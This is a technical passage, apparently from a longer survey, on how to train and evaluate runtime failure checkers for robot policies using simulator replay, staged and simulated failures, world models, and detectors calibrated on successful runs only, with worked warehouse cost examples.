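In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (October 2026) used replay on a large scale to test whether alarms are worth acting on. They recorded 1,562 attempts by two VLAs at simulated object-handling tasks, of which 262 failed. They saved the complete state of the simulator and policy every eight or ten steps, then ran 128,340 branches from these states with small random disturbances to the arm.

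Each branch either continued with the policy or began with a scripted recovery. In the script, the arm froze, sometimes lowered and opened its gripper, then backed away, and the policy took over again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of its chance of success was at least 50%. The table shows how many failed attempts had at least one recoverable state.

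| Policy and conditions | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened further | 87 | 51 | 41 |

With both responses available, 34 of the 66 failures in the first row were recoverable. The same script made recovery less likely for the weakened policies, so the value of an alarm depends on what the robot does next. Each attempt in the middle column failed, yet continuing from some point in it would probably have succeeded at least half the time. The result of a single released crossing can mislead in the same way, because it shows only one possible outcome and doesn't establish the risk.

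Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated when it pays to stop an attempt and start again. Their break-even false-alarm rate is

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × S / F

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that set off an alarm, S is the average cost saved by stopping such a failure early, and F is the average extra cost of a false alarm. If the actual false-alarm rate is higher than f*, never stopping is cheaper.

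They measured costs in resets and set the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1 resets. One simple monitor raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. On the altered tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, p was 13.7%, d was 87.9%, S was 0.09 and F was 1.24, so the break-even false-alarm rate was 1.0%. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so using it cost more than never intervening. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would break even with false alarms on only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful attempts, depending on the policy and when the false alarms occurred.

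On the altered tasks, none of the real monitors clearly did better than never intervening, although most scored well on AUROC and similar measures. But with the weakened policies, which failed more often, a detector modelled on *SAFE* reduced costs in three of six tests.

The limit is so low partly because failures did little harm. Every failed attempt ran out of time, so stopping it early saved only a little work. At the blind corners, p is 1% and d is 80%. If a collision is as bad as 10 needless stops, the break-even rate is 8%, slightly below the checker's 10% false-alarm rate. If it is as bad as 100, the break-even rate is 81%, and the checker is worthwhile.

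The checker breaks even if a collision is as bad as about 12 needless stops. A let-through estimate one standard error too low would give 25 stops, and one that is too high by the same amount would give 8. If collisions are far worse than that, even a rough estimate is enough to justify the checker.

Replay depends on restoring the original state accurately. In 3,000 test replays, the arm's movements matched the original exactly. But a stricter check exposed a mismatch in what the policy observed during the sensor-noise tests, and the team had to fix it and rerun those branches. Restoring the state of a real warehouse would be much harder, because logs don't record what a forklift driver intended to do.

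### Later human judgement

People can also study the recording and estimate how a stopped action would have ended. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examine a medical version of this problem in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Of 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest, 1,429 had unknown outcomes because doctors had limited their treatment or another fatal condition had interrupted it. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chance of regaining consciousness and surviving to leave hospital if treatment had continued, choosing from seven probability ranges.

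Shen and colleagues treat the answers as expert opinion, not as true outcomes. Experts may disagree because the outcome itself was uncertain, so averaging their answers may not reveal the true outcome. They therefore evaluate models separately on known outcomes and on agreement with the experts. Models with similar AUROCs on cases with known outcomes gave quite different probabilities for the cases with unknown outcomes. Training a model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on known outcomes.

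Small errors by reviewers can have a large effect when collisions are rare. Suppose warehouse reviewers recognise 90% of the 80 stops that prevented a collision, but also misjudge 10% of the 990 needless ones. They would report 72 + 99 = 171 prevented collisions, more than twice the true number. If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the total:

(171 − 0.1 × 1,070) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 80

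The team can use random let-through to measure those error rates. They can cut the video of each released crossing at the moment of the alarm, mix these clips with clips of real stops, and compare the reviewers' answers with the known outcomes. With only about four collisions a month, though, it would take a long time to measure how many dangerous stops the reviewers recognise.

In theory, human labels could make risky releases unnecessary. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) describes SABRE, an algorithm that keeps every candidate safety rule that fits the labels so far. The robot seeks out situations where the rules disagree, but takes only actions that are safe under all of them. Between episodes, a person labels the actions on which the rules disagree.

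Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot never takes an unsafe action during training, provided that every label is correct, the true rule is among the candidates, and the robot has a fallback that is known to be safe. A cleaning robot can stand still as its fallback, but a humanoid that stops mid-stride may fall.

### Training with an unknown outcome

If none of these methods is acceptable, the team can still record the outcome as unknown. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, does this when an operator ends an attempt. It records how long the robot had worked without finishing and treats the outcome as censored, a statistical term meaning that the event of interest might have happened after observation ended. Standard methods for censored data assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to the likely outcome. That assumption is reasonable when the robot stops because a shift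 ends, but not when a checker stops it because its behavior looks dangerous. *PhAIL* counts an operation that triggers a safety stop as a failure, which would overstate the danger if many stops were needless.

A more cautious approach is to give each unknown outcome a range of possible risks. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, use the recorded outcomes as they are and train the model to do well even under the least favourable risk in each range. For a standard linear model, they prove a limit on how far the model can be, after one round of this training, from one trained on all the true outcomes. The limit is proportional to the share of unknown outcomes multiplied by the average width of their ranges.

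At the blind corners, 10.7% of outcomes are hidden. Multiplying that share by the width of the range, which runs from 0 to 100%, gives 0.107. If a month of random let-through narrowed the range to 0 to 15%, the product would fall to 0.016. In Valdrighi and colleagues' simulated lending decisions, this method performed almost as well as training on every outcome. They also show that outcomes from earlier rounds can narrow the ranges if the risk in each situation changes only slightly when the model changes. This is another reason to keep logs from periods with a higher stopping threshold.

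## Adding failures from outside the logs, or training without them

Random let-through and simulator replay recover the outcomes of crossings that the robots at least started. They cannot show what happens when a robot brakes hard on a wet ramp with a tall load if no robot has ever done so. To cover such cases, the team can deliberately produce failures, or train the checker to recognize normal operation and treat departures from it as warnings.

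### Staged failures and altered demonstrations

The most direct method is to make a real robot fail under controlled conditions. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with 40 scripted demonstrations of an arm picking up a cup and putting it down. They altered the actions so that the arm gripped weakly, released the cup early, let it slip or tilted its wrist. Everything before the alteration stayed the same. The arm then carried out 140 altered sequences, and 107 failed.

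Running the altered sequences is important because many alterations do no harm. In simulation, 580 of the 822 altered sequences in the training data still completed the task. When the team labelled all 822 as failures, the model learned to predict failure for good actions too. Its average score for successful training sequences was 0.147, on a scale where failure is 0 and success is close to 1.

AHA, a vision-language model that Duan and colleagues published in 2025, learned to detect and explain failures from demonstrations that had been altered to fail. This kind of data takes little work to label because the procedure that creates a failure also supplies its label. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) warn that a detector may learn to recognise traces of the procedure instead of the failure.

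They tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, in which three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. The best general-purpose model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of failures judged correctly and the share of successes judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Five models built to detect robot failures scored 0.50 to 0.63. Specialised models also did worse than the general models they were built from, wherever a direct comparison was possible. AHA was not in the test. The results fit the warning but do not prove it, because specialised detectors are often trained on data from a single robot or laboratory, which could also explain the poor scores.

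### Deliberately changed scenes in *SAFECAST*

Another option is to change the scene and let the policy make its own mistakes. *SAFECAST* does this for the *SAFE* detector. In simulation, it adds distracting objects or rewords the instruction. On a real arm, it also changes the background and adds new objects. It reruns the policy under these changes and adds the runs to the detector's training data, its calibration data or both. For the VLA π0 on the real arm, this increased the training set from 44 runs to 76 and the calibration set from 42 to 72.

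The real-arm tests used stronger changes, including new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect), averaged over nine threshold settings.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Original *SAFE* detector | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
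| Changed scenes in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Changed scenes in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Changed scenes in both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The changed scenes helped with all four policies, and most of the improvement in F1 came from training on them. But for π0 on the real arm, every detector had a lower F1 than the useless rule of always predicting failure. That rule scores well when failures are common, as they were here. The detectors' low scores suggest that they missed many failures at some of the thresholds.

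*SAFECAST* states that the detector may still get worse under changes unlike those the researchers created, and that the method does not restore the formal conformal guarantee. For example, if a warehouse team adds clutter and rewords instructions, its checker will probably learn little about handling snow.

### Simulated failures and invented states

Simulation can produce failures without damaging anything. For *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built a realistic 3D copy of a robot's workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. In the copy, they moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30 degrees and disturbed the policy's actions. They trained a safety critic on the resulting runs, about 500 per task, of which about 40% failed. They state that the critic's assurances hold only within those ranges, and only if the lighting leaves the objects visible.

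Developers may not need to cause a failure if they can reliably calculate the right response to it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of robots to cross a shared space. During training, a safety filter corrected dangerous actions, which prevented collisions but also kept near-collisions out of the stored data, much as a warehouse checker does. The robots later had to work without the filter.

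To fill the gap, their software generates situations in which a robot is moving towards a nearby obstacle, wall or other robot. The filter calculates a safe action for each situation, and the policy learns to imitate that action without any robot carrying it out.

In a test with three robots and four obstacles, policies trained without the invented situations collided in 8% of episodes once the filter was gone. Policies trained with them had no collisions. When the same policies controlled 16 robots, the collision rate was 100% for those trained without the invented situations and 7% for those trained with them.

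Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy, but a team could use the same method to label invented states for a learned checker. The labels would be only as accurate as the filter's calculation. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter uses the exact positions of all robots and obstacles and a known model of how the robots move, so it works as well for invented states as for recorded ones. A filter learned from logs would be unreliable in states unlike those in its training data.

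Their mathematical limit on the chance of a collision also depends on which states the software generates. The limit is proportional to C, the largest factor by which any kind of state is more common in use than among the generated states. If robots spend 1% of their time in narrow gaps but only 0.1% of the generated states are narrow gaps, C is at least 10. If none of the generated states are narrow gaps, C is infinite and the limit no longer applies.

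### World models that expect success

A world model is a network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show if the robot carries out a given series of actions. A team could use one to generate examples of failures, but a model trained only on the fleet's logs has no other information about how things go wrong, so it will tend to predict what usually happened. A conventional simulator uses the laws of motion, which don't depend on the logs, but it leaves out any hazard its builders forgot.

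*MiraBench* (2026) gives an example in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the world model's video shows a clean lift. Such errors make policies look better than they are. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a line fitted to the predictions of existing models implies that a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time.

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested whether world models can tell good actions from bad ones that start in the same situation. In simulation, a released model rated 79% of 484 verified failures as likely successes, and its average scores for successful and failing actions differed by only 0.002. On a real robot arm, a model trained further on successful runs predicted a success-like ending for 27 of 30 failing sequences.

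Adding the altered sequences to the training data reduced the share of failures rated as likely successes to 30% in simulation and 10 of 30 on the arm. In three more training runs in simulation, the share fell less, to between 38 and 43%. The first retrained model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, compared with 31% for a model retrained without the altered sequences.

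Failures from ordinary operation helped much less. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared training on 140 failures that the policy produced by itself with training on 140 from altered demonstrations. The scores for successful and failing actions differed by 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures, compared with 0.124 after training on the altered demonstrations. However, the test failures came from the same kinds of alteration, which favoured the altered demonstrations.

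*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five world models with a trivial prediction in which nothing moves, using simulated clips of failed and successful grasps. The best model's error in predicting the objects' movement was only 10.4% lower than that of the trivial prediction, and two models did worse than the trivial prediction. A lack of failures in training may not be the whole explanation, because the one model with separate results for clips with and without failures did badly on both, with errors of 9.44 and 8.67 respectively. The simulator's unfamiliar appearance may have contributed.

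Zhao and colleagues then trained this model on simulated grasps, nearly half of them from failed attempts, with extra weight on the objects and points of contact. Its error fell by 21% on failures and 37% on the other clips. The same training raised another model's overall error from 9.57 to 11.62, so training on simulated failures does not reliably improve every world model. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also found that existing models predicted real robots' failed runs less accurately than their successful ones.

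A world model can learn from more than the fleet's logs. Waymo built its 2026 world model on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then adapted it to generate lidar readings as well as camera images. The company says it can now simulate situations its fleet has never observed, such as a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac.

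General videos can show what a flood looks like, but not what Waymo's lidar would record there. A realistic picture also does not establish how much water it takes to carry a car away. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for the model's accuracy on failures. Before using such a model to label dangerous actions, a team should test it on real failures that were not in its training data.

### Learning from successful runs alone

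The alternative is to train a checker without any failure data. It learns a score that stays low during successful runs and rises when something is unusual. Conformal calibration on successful runs then sets the alarm threshold.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine such scores in a system called FAIL-Detect. The paper's own score, logpZO, uses a network trained to convert observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The score is the sum of the squares of the network's output values, which tend to be unusually large for unfamiliar observations. The threshold changes during a run because some stages of a task normally vary more than others.

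They tested the scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a mid-run bump to the camera, and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. logpZO came first in 10 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 5 of 12 on the robot. Balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the robot, but these figures use the best score for each test, and a team could not know in advance which score that would be.

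*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, which raises an alarm only when a novelty signal and an uncertainty signal are both high. The novelty signal comes from a small network trained on successful runs to copy the outputs of a fixed random network. It copies them badly when the camera image is unfamiliar. For the uncertainty signal, FIPER samples many possible next actions from the policy and measures how widely they scatter. A choice between two clear options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, adds little to this signal. FIPER sums each signal over a short period so that one odd image does not cause an alarm.

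Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. Its average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO. FIPER caught 92% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes, although the researchers had calibrated it for false-alarm rates of 1 to 10%. The tests included changed scenes, and the proof of the false-alarm limit does not cover the type of threshold used. The researchers chose each method's settings by its results on the same five tasks, so all these scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

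*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, which combines a consistency check with a progress check. The policies it monitors plan several steps ahead, carry out the first few and plan again, so successive plans overlap. The consistency check adds up the disagreement between overlapping plans and raises an alarm if the total exceeds that of 95% of successful calibration runs. Calibration used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one.

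The progress check uses a general vision-language model to judge from the video so far whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so this check suits failures that are not urgent. In 20 real attempts to push a chair into place, the two checks together caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm.

Results for the same method can vary a lot between studies. On a simulated pushing task, Agia and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy above 90% for the consistency check. Römer and colleagues used data from that study with different settings and got 71%.

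### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking failure

Checkers trained on successes tend to raise alarms over things that are new but harmless, such as fresh floor tape, and to miss failures that look normal to the sensors, such as collisions with the low trailer.

Agia and colleagues measured both false alarms and missed failures. In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box, and the policy succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar dimensions. Three detectors that compared camera images with past ones flagged all of those successes, while the consistency check flagged 7%. But the consistency check caught only 44% of failures in tests where the policy was mostly steady but wrong, such as when it put an object in the wrong place. Adding the progress check raised this to 93% but increased false alarms by 7%.

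FAIL-Detect also had trouble with harmless novelty on the real robot. When thresholds were set using familiar conditions, some scores flagged every run in which the towel started out crumpled or was a new colour. Calibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but a team has to collect those successes first. Some alarms may have been reasonable, because Xu, Nguyen and colleagues observed that successful runs in the new conditions were often slow or jerky.

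Deployment logs make both errors more likely. If an earlier checker stopped every robot with a tall load, a new checker trained on the log's successes will treat tall loads as abnormal and continue to stop them. It will also learn to accept any failure mislabeled in the log as a success.

### Comparisons with detectors trained on failures

*SAFE* compared detectors trained with and without failures under the same conditions, using a policy that performs several tasks. Its own detector was trained on successes and failures, while the two best FAIL-Detect scores were trained on successes alone and overfitted to the training tasks. *SAFE* argues that a general-purpose policy often meets new tasks that it can handle, so a checker should not treat everything unfamiliar as a failure.

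On one of Jadhav and colleagues' simulated test sets, however, a simple measure of unusual activations beat a monitor that learned from outcomes, so neither approach is better in every setting.

*SAFE* also tested its detector on new tasks, not on new types of failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar design in simulation, training on seven tasks and testing on three others. A robot can fail at a new task in a familiar way, such as dropping the object, so these tests do not measure how a detector handles types of failure missing from its training data. A checker trained only on successes should have its greatest advantage on those failures.

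### Holding out whole failure types

A random split of the logs is even less informative. If the warehouse team randomly puts 80% of its 210 collisions in the training set and the rest in the test set, about 16 of the 20 trailer collisions will be in training and four in the test. Those four will then measure how well the checker recognises a hazard it was trained on.

Suppose the checker catches 90% of collisions of known types but only 30% of those of new types. The random split would give a detection rate of about 90%. If 5.7% of future collisions are of new types, as the Good–Turing estimate suggested, the true overall rate would be about 87%. The overall rate would be only about three percentage points lower, even though the checker would miss 70% of collisions of new types.

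A better test leaves out one type at a time:

1. Sort all recorded, staged and simulated failures into types before training.
2. Remove every failure of one type from the training and calibration data, including simulated versions.
3. Train one checker on the remaining failures and the successes, and another on the successes alone.
4. Set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate on the same successful runs.
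5. Measure each checker's miss rate on the missing type and its false-alarm rate on harmless changes, such as new floor tape.
6. Repeat the test for every type and report the results separately.

Xu, Hu and colleagues ran part of such a test on their simulated world model. The table shows the share of failures that the model rated as likely successes, combining their two test groups and averaging over two retrained models. It omits carry slips, for which they had only seven failures.

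| Type left out of the altered sequences | Failures tested | Released model | After training on the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient grip | 56 | 71% | 32% |
| Premature release | 67 | 72% | 37% |
| Oscillation during contact | 32 | 72% | 59% |
| Tilted wrist | 57 | 68% | 72% |

Weak grips and early releases can both end with a dropped object, which may be why training on one helped with the other. Training on the other types did not help with tilted wrists. When the training data included tilted wrists, the model rated 24% of a separate set of 49 such failures as likely successes, compared with 94% for a model trained without any altered sequences. A random split would have measured only the much more favorable case, in which training includes the type of failure being tested. Even the stricter test, which left that type out, was not completely independent, because other altered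 versions of the same demonstrations could remain in the training data.

The test also needs enough failures of each type to estimate the checker's detection rate precisely. If a checker catches 10 of 20 trailer collisions, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is 27% to 73%. Staging more collisions with a foam trailer would narrow that range, but the team should keep some natural collisions for the test in case the checker has learned to recognise the foam.
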